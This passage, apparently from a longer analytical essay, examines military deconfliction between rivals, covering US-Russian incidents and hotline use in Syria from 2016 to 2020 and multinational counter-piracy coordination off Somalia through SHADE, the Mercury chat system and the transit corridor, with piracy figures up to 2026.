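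American officers contacted the Russians immediately. Military Times' *Russia's attack on U.S.-backed rebels in Syria puzzles, frustrates the Pentagon* (2016) quotes a defence official as saying that the Russians did not respond at first. The Moscow Times' *Russia Bombed Base Used By U.S. in Syria*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the Americans did tell the Russians that the garrison was part of the campaign against Islamic State and that they should not attack it. Meanwhile two American F/A-18 fighters flew to al-Tanf, but when they left to refuel, the Russian aircraft came back and bombed the garrison again, about 90 minutes after the American call. Weiss and Ng add that an American surveillance aircraft tried to reach the pilots on the emergency frequencies the two sides had agreed, and that the pilots ignored it. American officials and rebel leaders said the attacks killed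 four people.

The two militaries held a video conference two days later. The Russians said they did not intend to strike al-Tanf again, but a week after the attack they had still not explained it to the Americans' satisfaction. The Russian ministry said that nobody had told it of an American-backed group in the area, and that the nearest ceasefire zone was 300 kilometres away. Bellingcat's *The al-Tanf Bombing* (2017) disputes this account. The ministry's explanation might excuse the first strike, but it cannot excuse the second unless the duty officers never passed the warning to the pilots. That is hard to believe, because the bombers returned when the American fighters had gone.

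Russian officers ignored American calls more systematically in September 2017, when the SDF was advancing down the east bank of the Euphrates. In his Stanley Center paper, Hamilton, then head of the American ground cell, describes "dirt strikes", his colleagues' name for Russian artillery shells or missiles that landed directly in front of the SDF's leading troops. The Russians would first call or email to say they believed Islamic State was in a certain place, he writes. The Americans would reply that American and SDF troops were there and ask the Russians to cancel the strike, but it usually went ahead. One such strike, on 17 September, wounded ten SDF fighters.

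Hamilton thinks these strikes were meant to stop the advance. If he is right, the American reply was harmful, because it confirmed to the Russians that they had the right location. Sharing troop positions with a rival protects the troops only if the rival wants to avoid hitting them.

### The attack near the Conoco plant

On 7 February 2018 about 500 fighters attacked an outpost beside the Conoco gas plant near Deir ez-Zor. Some 30 American special operations soldiers were there with the SDF. The attackers included Syrian soldiers and militiamen, but American officials said most were Russian mercenaries, probably from the Wagner Group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Putin, controlled the company. According to Hamilton, the attackers set out from the small area on the east bank that the Americans had let Russian and Syrian troops keep under the Amman agreement.

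American officers had repeatedly warned the Russians that week about the men gathering near the river. The Russians replied that they had no control over them, although the Americans could hear Russian on the fighters' radios. The fullest account is a New York Times reconstruction based on Pentagon documents, which the Australian broadcaster SBS republished as *How a four-hour battle between Russian mercenaries and US commandos unfolded*.

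The force began edging towards the plant at 3 p.m. At 8.30 p.m. three tanks came within a mile of it. At about 10.30 p.m. the attackers opened fire with tanks, artillery and mortars, and the Americans took cover in foxholes. For the first 15 minutes, American officers called their Russian counterparts and urged them to stop the attack. When that failed, the troops fired warning shots, but the attackers kept coming. American drones, fighters, B-52 bombers, gunships and helicopters then struck them for about three hours. By around 2 a.m. the attackers were retreating. The attack wounded one SDF fighter and no Americans.

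Nobody agrees on how many of the attackers died, or who they were.

| Who gave the figure | Reported dead |
|---|---|
| Pentagon, in the first days | About 100 attackers |
| Documents obtained by the New York Times | 200 to 300 attackers |
| Russian officials, at first | Four Russian citizens, perhaps dozens more |
| A Syrian officer | About 100 Syrian soldiers |
| Mike Pompeo, at his confirmation hearing as secretary of state | A "couple hundred" Russians |

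Sources in Syria told Der Spiegel that Iranian-backed militias had suffered most of the losses, according to The National Interest's *Did Russia and America Almost Go to War in Syria?*

Mattis, the defence secretary, later told senators that "the Russian high command in Syria assured us it was not their people". He had then directed Dunford "for the force, then, to be annihilated". A Pentagon spokeswoman quoted by RFE/RL also said the Russians had given assurances that none of their people were involved. Task & Purpose's *Pro-Assad Forces In Syria Attack US Troops, Leave Sadder But Wiser* quotes a coalition spokesman on a further promise that Russian forces would not fight coalition troops in the area.

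A call on a deconfliction line can stop an attack only if the officer who takes it can give orders to the attackers. Once the Russians at Khmeimim said they could not, the Americans had nobody to negotiate with. However, the denial also made it easier for the Americans to shoot, since officially they were not shooting at Russian forces. The Russian military disavowed the attack and did not retaliate for the deaths, which the denial had also made easier.

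Whether the Russian officers were lying is still in dispute. Hamilton thinks Russia probably approved the attack or at least knew about it beforehand. In his view the likely aims were to seize oil and gas installations, to gain ground, and to show the SDF that the Americans would not protect it. He thinks Russia used mercenaries so that it could deny involvement if things went wrong. Weiss and Ng are less sure. A Prigozhin company had a contract for a quarter of the oil and gas from the installations it secured in Syria, and Prigozhin was reportedly feuding with the defence ministry over other contracts. The officers at Khmeimim may have had no say. But American intelligence reportedly overheard Prigozhin saying that a Russian minister had approved the attack.

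Either the Russian officers gave the Americans false information over the channel when they most needed the truth, or several hundred armed Russians were fighting in Syria outside the Russian command's control, and no call to Khmeimim could have turned them back.

### The Syrian jet

The Americans had no line to the Syrian government, so they had to ask the Russians to restrain its forces, with mixed results. In May 2017, a column of Syrian vehicles and tanks drove into the agreed perimeter around al-Tanf, and American officers asked the Russians to help. The column ignored the warnings, and the coalition bombed it.

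A month later the same problem led the coalition to shoot down a Syrian aircraft. According to U.S. Central Command's *Coalition Defends Partner Forces from Syrian Fighter Jet Attack* (2017), pro-Assad forces attacked Ja'Din, a town south of Tabqa, at about 4.30 p.m. on 18 June 2017, wounding several SDF fighters and driving the rest out. Ja'Din was about two kilometres inside the SDF's side of an agreed boundary. Coalition aircraft stopped the advance with a show of force, and officers telephoned the Russians to get the firing stopped. At 6.43 p.m. a Syrian Su-22 dropped bombs near SDF fighters, and an American F/A-18E immediately shot it down.

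In a statement carried by the state news agency TASS, the Russian defence ministry said that the coalition had not used the deconfliction line, that Russian aircraft had been flying in Syrian airspace at the time, and that the Su-22 had been supporting troops against Islamic State. The Russian and American accounts may be compatible, because the American statement describes a call about the fighting on the ground but does not mention a second call to warn that a missile was about to be fired. There was probably no time for a second call because bombs were already falling, but a Russian pilot nearby would have wanted the warning.

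Moscow's announcement that it was suspending the memorandum led the coalition to move some of its aircraft and Australia to temporarily stop its strikes in Syria, according to Russia Matters' *Russia in Syria Monitor, June 13-20, 2017* (2017). Within two days, though, a Pentagon spokesman said the Russians had done nothing that caused concern. In footage from Reuters' *U.S. working to restore Syria "deconfliction" link with Russia* (2017), Dunford said deconfliction was in the two countries' "mutual interest". Task & Purpose's *US Coalition Hints It Might Still Be In Contact With Russian Forces* reported that by 23 June a coalition spokesman had hinted that the line was in use.

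Russia could not fully control its ally, and in September 2018 the Syrian military mistakenly shot down a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance plane. The Americans had trouble with their own partners, some of whom used the protected zone at al-Tanf as a staging area. Weiss and Ng quote an American official as saying that Assad's government "probably sees us as duplicitous and liars".

### Danger as a way to bargain

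The November 2017 agreement required notice before any crossing of the Euphrates. Afterwards, Russian and Syrian aircraft still flew over the river six to eight times a day, about 10 per cent of their flights, according to an American air force spokesman quoted in The Times of Israel's *US jets fire warning flares as Russian planes enters Syria buffer zone*.

Some of the crossings were dangerous. On 15 November a Russian Su-24 passed almost head-on within 300 feet of two American A-10 ground-attack planes, and one A-10 pilot swerved to avoid a collision. Two days later an armed Su-24 flew over coalition troops and their partners three times and did not answer the radio, while two F-22 fighters stayed behind it "in a position to fire". Business Recorder reported both incidents. In mid-December F-22s spent 40 minutes trying to drive off Russian jets with flares and chaff, clouds of metal that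 confuse radar, according to Fortune (2017). One F-22 pilot had to manoeuvre hard to avoid a crash.

The figure of 10 per cent does not prove that Russia was provoking the Americans. The Americans made the count, and Russia had troops to protect on the east bank, so some pilots may have crossed for ordinary reasons and failed to call. Russian flights also moved with the fighting. In his U.S. Central Command briefing of 13 February 2018, Harrigian, the American air commander, said that Russian flying had shifted to north-western Syria and that encounters had fallen sharply from two months before. Still, it is hard to explain as carelessness an armed jet circling over troops three times without answering its radio.

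Hamilton argues that Russia ran such risks because it had more at stake in Syria than the United States but fewer forces there, and compensated by tolerating more danger. Its officers would raise tension to force a conversation about something they wanted, then ease off once they had it. He calls this "escalate to de-escalate", a phrase borrowed from arguments about Russian nuclear doctrine. His main example is the dirt strikes of September 2017, which partly worked because the Amman talks that followed let Russia keep its foothold east of the river.

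Russia may have had a similar purpose when it bombed al-Tanf in 2016. American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Russia had attacked the garrison in June, and a camp used by families of CIA-backed fighters on 12 July, to press Washington into closer cooperation, according to The Express Tribune's *Russian warplanes targeted US, British outpost in Syria* (2016). The White House and the State Department compromised to avoid a military escalation. But the strikes hardened opposition to cooperation at the Pentagon and the CIA, the two institutions that would have to share their secrets with Russia.

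### The plan to strike together

John Kerry, the US secretary of state, had been trying since late 2015 to get a ceasefire between Assad and his opponents. His officials understood that Putin would want joint strikes on terrorist groups in return, so Washington first had to decide which groups to strike. Some officials at the State Department and the National Security Council preferred to target Islamic State because it was a clearly defined enemy and Russia could attack it around Palmyra and Deir ez-Zor, which the coalition could not then reach. Strikes there would also draw Russian bombers away from western Syria, where the moderate opposition was strongest.

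Carter and the Pentagon opposed a broader partnership with Russia. They said that the coalition did not need Russia's help, that Russia's disregard for civilian lives could discredit the coalition, and that a partnership would treat Moscow as an equal while Western governments were trying to isolate it. They insisted on limiting any cooperation to fighting al-Nusra, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Syria, and Obama sided with them. Weiss and Ng think this may have been the worst choice available. Al-Nusra's fighters often operated alongside American-backed rebels, and Russia used this to justify heavier bombing of places where those rebels were strong.

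A ceasefire in February 2016 reduced the violence for a while, but by April the fighting had resumed. Kerry then tried something bigger. He reached a provisional agreement with Russia in July, and the two governments settled the plan in September. The terms ran in sequence:

1. A new ceasefire would hold for seven days.
2. The United States and Russia would then set up a joint centre to share targeting data and coordinate airstrikes against al-Nusra and Islamic State.
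3. In return, Russia would make Assad stop bombing the moderate opposition in agreed zones, and would limit his aircraft there to humanitarian, medical and rescue missions.

The third term attracted Kerry most. Assad's air force was dropping barrel bombs on besieged towns, and Washington had ruled out using force to stop it. Kerry and his supporters also argued that the deal could lead to a lasting political settlement, and they could cite as a precedent the 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to remove Assad's chemical weapons. But Obama was threatening airstrikes then, and American and Russian experts had already held several rounds of secret talks on the subject. In 2016 there was no such threat, and the two militaries had held no serious discussions about how to work together.

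The Pentagon and the CIA opposed the plan to pool targets with Russia. It would have meant showing Russian officers some American intelligence on Syria, and Russian aircraft had bombed the families of CIA-backed fighters two months earlier. Defense Secretary Ash Carter later said that he had also not wanted the United States associated "either politically or morally" with what Russia was doing. He thought the Russians were trying to trap the Americans into cooperating.

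The ceasefire began in mid-September. On its fifth day, coalition aircraft bombed Syrian troops near Deir ez-Zor. On 19 September the Syrian military declared the ceasefire over, and aircraft, reportedly Russian, bombed a humanitarian aid convoy. The Syrian military soon launched its final assault on rebel-held parts of Aleppo. The joint centre never started work.

The Syrian military had already broken the ceasefire before the strike, so the error about the airfield and the 27-minute wait do not fully explain the collapse. The strike did give Damascus a grievance, which a better deconfliction call might have reduced. But Weiss and Ng argue that Assad and Moscow had every reason to wreck the deal, since they were winning and faced no penalty. Robert Malley, Obama's Middle East adviser, told Weiss and Ng that Russia had been "very adept at playing for time" and then eroding whatever it had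 agreed to.

The more modest arrangement, the line between the two headquarters, outlasted the ambitious one. Within a month the headquarters were using it to discuss the near miss of 17 October.

### Whether the line or the firepower kept the peace

American and Russian regular forces never fought a battle in Syria. Officers and analysts explain this in two ways.

Hamilton thought in 2018 that the line deserved the credit. In June 2017, just as Russia was announcing the mechanism's suspension, the BBC's defence correspondent judged that it had generally worked well. Even after the Conoco attack, General Joseph Votel, then head of U.S. Central Command, told Congress that the line "remains an effective way to de-conflict our forces" (quoted in Code and Dagger, *US, Russia Still Talking on De-Conflicting Line After Deadly Mercenary Debacle*).

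The rival account credits American weapons, and much of the evidence for it also comes from Hamilton. In his Stanley Center paper he says that the Russian military probes its adversaries' red lines but stops when it finds a clear interest and the will to defend it. His examples are the Conoco battle and the Russian commander who backed down when Townsend offered him a fight over al-Tanf. Hudson Institute's *A U.S. Battlefield Victory Against Russia's Little Green Men* similarly argues that a state facing deniable fighters should repel them at once, without waiting to find out who sent them. But the article also reports that another force including Russian mercenaries later crossed the Euphrates towards the base, so the heavy defeat at Conoco did not end the probing.

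These accounts are difficult to test against each other because the calls apparently continued through both of Russia's announced suspensions, and the two forces never operated close together without a phone line between them.

A telephone call was enough to stop an incident that neither side wanted, such as the bombing of Syrian troops near Deir ez-Zor, although that call took far too long. Calls alone did little when one side was acting deliberately. Russian aircraft left al-Tanf alone while American fighters were overhead and returned when the fighters had gone. The Syrian column, the Su-22 and the force at the Conoco plant all kept going until the Americans fired on them.

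In 2019 the United States pulled out of parts of northern Syria, and Russian troops moved in. The deconfliction line was still open, but the Russians grew bolder, and in August 2020 an altercation with them injured American soldiers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *U.S. Troops Injured in Altercation with Russian Forces* (2020) linked such challenges to the withdrawal. In it, Hamilton said that in 2017 the Russians had escalated against America's partners but had tended to be careful when American troops were present. He wanted an immediate and forceful response.

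Deterring attacks by force still depended partly on the line, because the other side had to hear the threat. After the dirt strikes, the Americans told the Russians at Khmeimim that coalition advisers were embedded with the SDF, so a strike on the SDF might kill them and start a fight between the two countries. The Russians used the line for threats as well. In early September 2018 they gave notice, by telephone and in a written message to the American commander, that they and the Syrian army planned to attack militants inside the al-Tanf zone. Within days, US Marines were holding live-fire exercises there. The Russians and Syrians did not carry out the attack, and the Americans kept the base.

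## SHADE and the navies off Somalia

Some 40 navies were hunting the same pirates off Somalia in late 2009, and the Chinese, Indian, Russian and Japanese ships among them took orders only from their own governments. The navies relied on the SHADE meetings in Bahrain, an internet chat room, and a pair of shipping lanes marked on a chart. They had no memorandum like the one American and Russian officers used to keep their forces apart in Syria, and no boundary like the Euphrates.

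### How the meetings began

In 2008, Somali pirates seized so many ships for ransom, including the Saudi-owned oil tanker Sirius Star, that three Western-led groups responded with warships. The Combined Maritime Forces (CMF), an American-led coalition based in Bahrain, was already patrolling the region. NATO sent escorts for ships carrying United Nations food aid. The European Union began its first naval operation, Atalanta, in December.

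EUNAVFOR, the EU force, also dates SHADE to December 2008. According to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Naval Leaders Meet to Coordinate Counter-Piracy Efforts* (2009), CMF staff decided to hold working-level meetings after the coalition formed its own counter-piracy task force, which took over that work in January 2009. They counted the 26 May meeting as their fourth. The December contacts may have been less formal. Erickson and Strange (2013) write in *Chinese Antipiracy Operations in the Gulf of Aden* that the founders all saw the benefits of a "loose confederation of the willing".

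Other navies joined within months. Officers from China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Japan and South Korea attended the May meeting. Twenty-six nations attended in September, and Ukraine was the newest. Erickson and Strange quote Dave Bancroft, a Royal Navy officer who had started his career chasing Russian submarines. At SHADE he sat on an American base between a Russian admiral and a Chinese brigadier general.

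The newcomers, which the other navies call "independent deployers", kept their own command. Erickson and Strange list China, India, Iran, Japan, Malaysia and Russia as independent deployers. All of the navies could easily agree on pirates as an enemy, because the pirates robbed for money and had no government behind them.

### The legal basis

Under the law of the sea, any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas. That right does not cover territorial waters, and Somalia's weak transitional government could not police its waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. In 2008 the UN Security Council passed a series of resolutions, including Resolution 1846, which let states pursue pirates inside those waters, and Resolution 1851, which let them fight pirates on shore. The EU force cited Resolutions 1814, 1816, 1838 and 1846 as the basis for its operation, according to the United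 Nations' *Press Conference by Chief of Staff of European Union Anti-Piracy Operation* (2010).

China voted for the resolutions but has repeatedly said that foreign forces should act in Somali waters only with the Somali government's permission. The resolutions did not create SHADE or oblige anyone to attend, but they meant that no navy had to dispute another's right to be there. In Syria, by contrast, Russia had Assad's invitation and the United States did not.

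### A meeting without orders

SHADE met monthly in 2009 and quarterly by 2012. Christian Bueger, a maritime security scholar who attended in December 2024, describes it as an annual dialogue (*News from the Western Indian Ocean maritime security. A visit to SHADE*). The United States pays for the meetings, but Erickson and Strange stress that American commanders assign no tasks there and that every navy keeps a veto over its participation. The CMF and the EU force jointly chaired the first meetings. NATO later took its turn, and its officers chaired the 37th meeting, according to Cardiff University's *37th SHADE Conference held in Bahrain*. By November 2017 the chair rotated between only the CMF and the EU force.

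The tone at SHADE is deliberately mild. According to *SHADE*, a web page of MSCIO, the EU force's shipping centre, the rule against criticising a nation also covers politically sensitive comments. By contrast, the American and Soviet navies complained about each other at their annual Incidents at Sea reviews. SHADE's members can be polite because their ships were not harassing one another off Somalia, but they still discuss mistakes. In September 2012 Lieutenant Colonel Chen Peiling described how the Chinese navy had escorted a Taiwanese fishing vessel, the Shiuh-fu 1, after pirates released it. Somebody had also asked the EU force to help the same ship. Members worried about the duplication and thought that all such requests should go through the shared chat system.

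Shipping companies also attend SHADE meetings. Industry experts joined Chinese, Russian and Indian officers at the July 2009 meeting, according to MarineLink's *Bahrain Meeting on Counterpiracy* (2009), and in 2017 a panel of company security officers spoke. The navies need the companies there because navies can't give merchant ships orders. The Combined Maritime Forces describe their advice to shipmasters as "in no way directive". At the December 2024 meeting, delegates paid a €60 fee and the organisers asked them not to wear uniform, according to EUNAVFOR's *52nd SHADE* (2024).

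### Mercury

Between meetings, the navies talk on Mercury, an unclassified chat system that dates from 2009. Before that they used commercial email. Mercury lets every participant's staff see the same messages in real time, and the Chinese navy watches it regularly.

The more secure alternatives failed. CMF members use CENTRIXS, a classified network that requires American software on their ships. Erickson and Strange thought that China and Russia were unlikely ever to allow this, and the Americans provide the system only to navies they trust. The United States also tried to build a support tool for SHADE called SHADE-t, but other navies were uneasy about installing American equipment, and the tool needed much more bandwidth.

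Mercury carried less sensitive information, which is probably why everyone was willing to use it. A drawback for the Western navies was that Chinese officers used it to learn NATO procedures and vocabulary, including code words that the others typed openly. Erickson and Strange also warn that Mercury cannot replace the cooperation that secure communications allow. As in Syria, the rivals exchanged locations and intentions but withheld most of their intelligence, though China shared some patrol-aircraft images in 2012.

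### The corridor and the convoys

Experts thought that close protection for every merchant ship in the Gulf of Aden would take more than 50 warships, according to gCaptain's *UKMTO Transit Corridor*. The navies had far fewer, so in 2009 they asked merchant ships to use a single route, the Internationally Recommended Transit Corridor. The corridor grew out of a patrol area that a CMF task force had helped to mark out the year before. It has two lanes, each five nautical miles wide, with a two-mile buffer between them, according to MSCIO. Eastbound ships steer 072° and westbound ships 252°.

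The corridor concentrated the merchant ships, so the navies could divide it lengthwise into patrol boxes and put a warship in each. Captain Paul Chivers, the EU force's chief of staff, said in January 2010 that it took at least six ships to make the corridor safe. China was then running its own convoys outside the corridor, and moved their route five miles north to avoid overlapping with the CMF's patrols. This was deconfliction in the strict sense, and China had to give up almost nothing to do it.

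The independent navies mostly preferred convoys, in which a warship sails with a group of merchant ships. At first the Chinese, Indian and Japanese convoys set off within a few hours of one another, leaving long stretches of the day with no convoy. Rear Admiral Monty Khanna of the Indian navy described the problem in February 2012, when the three navies had just begun to coordinate their schedules. One acted as the "reference" navy for three months and set its timetable, and the others scheduled their convoys to fill the gaps. They coordinated 29 escorts between January and March 2012, ten by China, ten by India and nine by Japan. South Korea joined by the middle of the year, and Russia took part informally. The officers who ran the arrangement met the day before each SHADE meeting, and the EU force's shipping centre published the schedules on its website.

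Matching the convoys went beyond deconfliction to coordination, and it brought together two serious rivals, China and India. Erickson and Strange describe it as the first working relationship at sea between the two navies. They think it was mainly one of convenience, and expected the two countries to go on competing in the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea.

### One ship's passage

A hypothetical bulk carrier is sailing from Suez to Mumbai at 12 knots in about 2012. Before it reaches the gulf, its owners register the voyage with the EU force's shipping centre, giving the ship's speed, crew size and freeboard (the height of the deck above the water). Pirates climb aboard from small boats, so slow ships with low decks are the easiest to take, and naval staff can identify them from the form. The owners also report to UKMTO, a British naval office in Dubai that keeps in touch with merchant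 ships.

The captain could apply to join a national convoy, for instance by emailing a form to the Chinese navy. Suppose no convoy leaves that day, so he chooses a group transit instead. Ships in a group transit enter the corridor at different times, depending on their speed, so that they cross the most dangerous stretch close together, at an hour when pirates seldom attack. Suppose naval staff want every ship to be 240 nautical miles into the corridor at 4 a.m.

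| Speed | Time to cover 240 nautical miles | When the ship must enter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 24 hours | 4 a.m. the day before |
| 12 knots | 20 hours | 8 a.m. the day before |
| 16 knots | 15 hours | 1 p.m. the day before |

If ships passed in a steady stream, pirates could find a target at any hour. Grouping the ships leaves pirates only one short period in which to attack, and the warships know when it is.

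The bulk carrier enters the corridor at 8 a.m. with barbed wire along its rails, fire hoses ready and extra lookouts on deck. It passes through a series of patrol boxes, where one warship may be under NATO command and the next under Chinese command. The captain may not see either ship, but MSCIO tells masters that this does not make the scheme less protective.

At 6 p.m., about 120 miles in, two skiffs head for the ship. The captain calls UKMTO, speeds up and starts to weave. If the pirates get a ladder up, the crew will lock themselves in the citadel, a strengthened room with its own communications. The alarm has gone out on Mercury. The nearest warship replies that it is on its way, so the others can stay where they are.

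Navies under separate commands sometimes responded together. On 24 July 2009, an Italian warship from the EU force, a Turkish one from NATO and an Indian one under national command worked together to deter a possible attack. A month later, an EU warship and a South Korean helicopter from the CMF's task force answered the same emergency call.

The corridor is nearly 500 nautical miles long, so the bulk carrier takes about 41 hours to pass through it. The ship then enters the Arabian Sea, where pirates use captured fishing vessels as bases far from land and there are no patrol boxes.

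### China asks for the chair

Pirates had begun attacking much further out to sea when, in mid-October 2009, Beijing proposed dividing the waters around the Horn of Africa into zones, with one country responsible for security in each. Rear Admiral Yin Zhuo told China Daily (2009) that patrols would be denser if each country looked after a specific area. He also said that China had no formal relations with NATO, and that working more closely together would mean sharing intelligence codes. Another Chinese admiral complained that some navies were secretly observing others, and separate zones would have given them less to observe.

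Giving each navy its own zone would have been a simpler form of deconfliction than SHADE's, similar to what American and Russian commanders later did along the Euphrates. Erickson and Strange point out that some waters are much busier than others, so equal shares would waste ships. They add that some navies are weaker than others, and no government would want to admit that it couldn't protect its zone. The EU, NATO and the CMF instead wanted agreed rules for working together in the corridor, and Bruxelles2's *China acquires the right to take the lead in anti-piracy coordination* described the disagreement as deep.

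On 7 and 8 November the Chinese military invited the three Western-led groups, India, Russia and Japan to Beijing. It asked them to clarify areas of responsibility and to rotate SHADE's chair so that China could sometimes hold it. The EU delegation supported the rotation, according to EUNAVFOR. Commodore Tim Lowe, the CMF's British deputy commander, publicly welcomed China's request. Privately he told an American diplomat that he was frustrated because the Chinese officers seemed unwilling to compromise or unfamiliar with the idea, according to a leaked cable from the U.S. Consulate Hong Kong, *CHINA WANTS TO LEAD INTERNATIONAL FIGHT ON SOMALI PIRATES* (2009).

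After more talks in Bahrain and New York, the two sides reached a compromise in January 2010. China would keep at least one warship in the corridor, which would make it eligible to co-chair SHADE. Baird Maritime's *China to send naval ship to help anti-piracy patrol mission* reported that the ship would patrol a stretch of 60 nautical miles and that the chair would rotate every three to four months. China would therefore get a small zone of its own within a scheme run by others. According to the 2010 *CHAIRMAN'S CONCLUSIONS* of the Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia, the campaign's diplomatic forum, India wanted naval work elsewhere in the Indian Ocean to count towards eligibility for the chair as well.

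The South China Morning Post's *China to lead anti-piracy patrols* reported that China had won approval to lead the coordination. But Chivers had said there was no date for it, and it never happened. Erickson and Strange, writing in 2013, say that American naval officials called the press reports wrong. They also note that only multinational groups had ever chaired SHADE, so China would have been the first single country to do so. Under SHADE's terms of reference, a chair must provide "enduring assets available for task allocation within the IRTC", the corridor. China did assign a ship to monitor the corridor alongside the CMF's, so it at least partly met this requirement. The obstacle may have been "task allocation", which meant accepting a patrol box from a common scheme.

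China stayed in SHADE. By March 2013, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo had attended all 27 meetings, and China had stopped promoting its zones there. Chinese warships that had finished their escort duties filled gaps in the other navies' patrols south of the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait into the Red Sea. Losing the chair reduced China's prestige somewhat but not its freedom of action, because the chair could not give orders to anyone.

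### The rise and fall of the attacks

The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), part of the International Chamber of Commerce, counts the attacks that ships report to it. Its yearly totals for Somali pirates, which include attacks in the Gulf of Aden and the Red Sea, peaked in 2011.

| Year | Attacks, including failed ones | Ships hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 111 | 42 |
| 2009 | 217 | 47 |
| 2010 | 219 | 49 |
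| 2011 | 237 | 28 |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 |
| 2013 | 15 | 2 |
| 2014 | 11 | 0 |
| 2015 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are minimums, especially for small craft. Many Iranian fishing dhows sail unregistered with their tracking transmitters off, according to MarineLink's *Somali Pirates Hijack Iranian Dhow, Marking Fourth Off Somalia in 2026* (2026), and their seizures attract little notice.

### What stopped the pirates

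The organisers of SHADE have tended to credit the navies for the fall in piracy. In its paper for the December 2024 meeting, the EU force said it had reduced piracy through active patrolling and a strong presence. But the warships arrived in 2008, SHADE began meeting that December, and pirates then made more than 200 attacks a year for three years. If patrols and meetings had been enough, attacks should have fallen sooner.

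The corridor worked in the water it covered. Chivers said that pirates had not taken any ships in the Gulf of Aden in the last five months of 2009, but that pirate activity in the Somali basin, the open ocean to the south-east, was at an all-time high. In November that year pirates attacked the oil tanker BW Lion 1,000 nautical miles east of Mogadishu. Patrols in the gulf had apparently moved some of the piracy elsewhere. Between June and September 2012, some 5,500 merchant ships crossed the gulf, and pirates attacked three and captured none. The navies had also become more aggressive by then. In May 2012 EU helicopters fired on a pirate camp on a Somali beach and reportedly destroyed boats, fuel and an arms store. Hijackings had already fallen by almost half in 2011, before the raid.

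The ships' own precautions probably deserve some of the credit. Shipping bodies had drawn up "best management practices", such as sailing fast, blocking gangways and registering the voyage. Chivers said that up to 75% of shippers were following them by early 2010, and that pirates almost never captured the ships of those who did. This is weaker evidence for the precautions than it seems, because companies that took them may also have run faster ships with higher decks, which pirates would have left alone anyway.

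Armed guards became common after the warships arrived. Participants at a shipping conference in Hong Kong in November 2009 strongly opposed arming merchant ships, partly because they feared it would make the violence worse. Within a few years many owners were hiring guards, and American officials were pointing out that pirates had not captured a single ship that carried them. The fall in attacks coincided more closely with the spread of guards than with the arrival of the warships. Guards may not always prevent a hijacking, though. The crew of the Azini, an Iranian dhow that pirates hijacked in October 2026, reportedly included two Somali security guards.

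Others argued that piracy had to be dealt with on land. Lawrence Wong, a Hong Kong police officer working with Interpol, told the American consulate in 2009 that piracy offered high profits at little risk and would continue until law and order improved on shore. General Chen Bingde, then chief of China's general staff, argued in 2011 that the men in the boats were "simply low-ranking ones" and that countries should go after their bosses in Somalia. Both arguments give good reason to expect piracy to return, since the pirates' backers could wait, but they don't show that change on shore caused the fall after 2011.

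The warships, the guards and the precautions all increased over the same few years, and no sea route went without them for comparison, so their effects are hard to separate. Each probably helped. SHADE contributed indirectly. Coordinating the convoys closed gaps that had left ships without an escort for hours, and a Chinese ship in the corridor was meant to free others for the Somali basin. These changes made the patrols more efficient, but nobody can count the hijackings they prevented. Attendance at the meetings is even weaker evidence of SHADE's effect, because SHADE met every month while piracy was rising and less and less often after it had collapsed.

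### The return of piracy

In December 2023 pirates seized the bulk carrier Ruen and held it until Indian commandos recaptured it three months later. The IMB recorded eight incidents off Somalia in 2024, five in 2025 and 13 in the first seven months of 2026 (MarineLink, *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High*, 2026). Somali pirates hijacked eight vessels between January and September, the only hijackings the IMB counted worldwide, and took 94% of the crew members seized as hostages (Xinhua, *Int'l maritime body urges vigilance amid resurgence of Somalia piracy*, 2026). The total is still far below those of 2009 to 2011.

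gCaptain's *Piracy Observer Says Somali Incidents Rising as Navies Stretched* (2026) connected the rise with two regional conflicts that had drawn warships away. One is the war involving Iran. The other is presumably the fighting around the Red Sea, where the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, have attacked merchant ships. If that is right, it supports the case for naval patrols, since the corridor, Mercury and SHADE all continued while the pirates came back. What had changed was the number of warships available.

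SHADE's organisers have tried to adapt. The December 2024 meeting focused on the Red Sea, and delegates agreed on a single registration form for ships and quarterly follow-up meetings, according to EUNAVFOR's *52nd SHADE CONFERENCE IN BAHRAIN* (2024). More than 150 people attended in October 2025. At the latest meeting, in the Seychelles on 25 and 26 November 2026, delegates discussed whether to extend Mercury and the division of patrols to other threats.

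Two days after that meeting ended, six armed pirates boarded the container ship Marsa Virgo off Yemen. The crew locked themselves in the citadel, the pirates left, and military units confirmed that everyone was safe. *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the authorities had not disclosed why the pirates gave up. The locked citadel and the approach of a warship are both possible reasons, so it is hard to credit even one failed hijacking to a single measure. Pirates still held the tanker Asana, which they had seized in July.

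### Who still comes

China still takes part in SHADE. EUNAVFOR's *54th EDITION OF SHADE* (2026) thanks the Chinese escort group and the Indian navy for their contributions to the Seychelles meeting. However, China may not be running convoys, since MSCIO has listed "no convoy" for China in either direction.

Russia's attendance is harder to trace. Its officers kept attending after Washington broke off military talks over Crimea in 2014. They were in Bahrain with NATO and American officers in November 2016, according to the Combined Maritime Forces' *Information sharing is key at the 39th SHADE Conference in Bahrain* (2016), and EUNAVFOR reported that Russia gave a presentation on its patrols a year later. The organisers' published accounts do not record a Russian delegation at any later meeting. EUNAVFOR's reports on the meetings of 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not mention Russia, but they are short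 and the 2025 one names no national navies, so Russian officers could have attended without being mentioned.

Ukraine joined when Russia was already a regular participant and the two countries were at peace. EUNAVFOR's three recent reports do not mention Ukraine either. There is therefore no good evidence that Russian and Ukrainian officers have both attended SHADE since the full-scale invasion of 2022, nor proof that they haven't. Neither country is formally barred. Registration for the 2025 meeting was open to anyone interested, according to MSCIO's *53rd SHADE* (2025), but the EU force and the American-led CMF, which organised it, reviewed every application.

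## What makes an enemy common, and whether open war rules it out

Navies that distrusted one another could meet in Bahrain partly because none of them benefited from Somali piracy. It was harder to treat Islamic State in Syria as a common enemy, and the American and Russian governments argued over which groups to bomb. Two rivals can both denounce and even attack an armed group while one of them benefits from its survival.

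An enemy is fully common to two rivals, A and B, if it passes four tests.

1. Both want it stopped. They may rank it differently among their aims, but each would rather see it gone than leave it alone.
2. Neither can use it against the other. A cannot arm it, steer it towards B, or sit back while it wears B down.
3. It cannot make a separate peace with one of them. If it can credibly promise to spare A, then A loses most of its reason to fight and B has to carry on alone.
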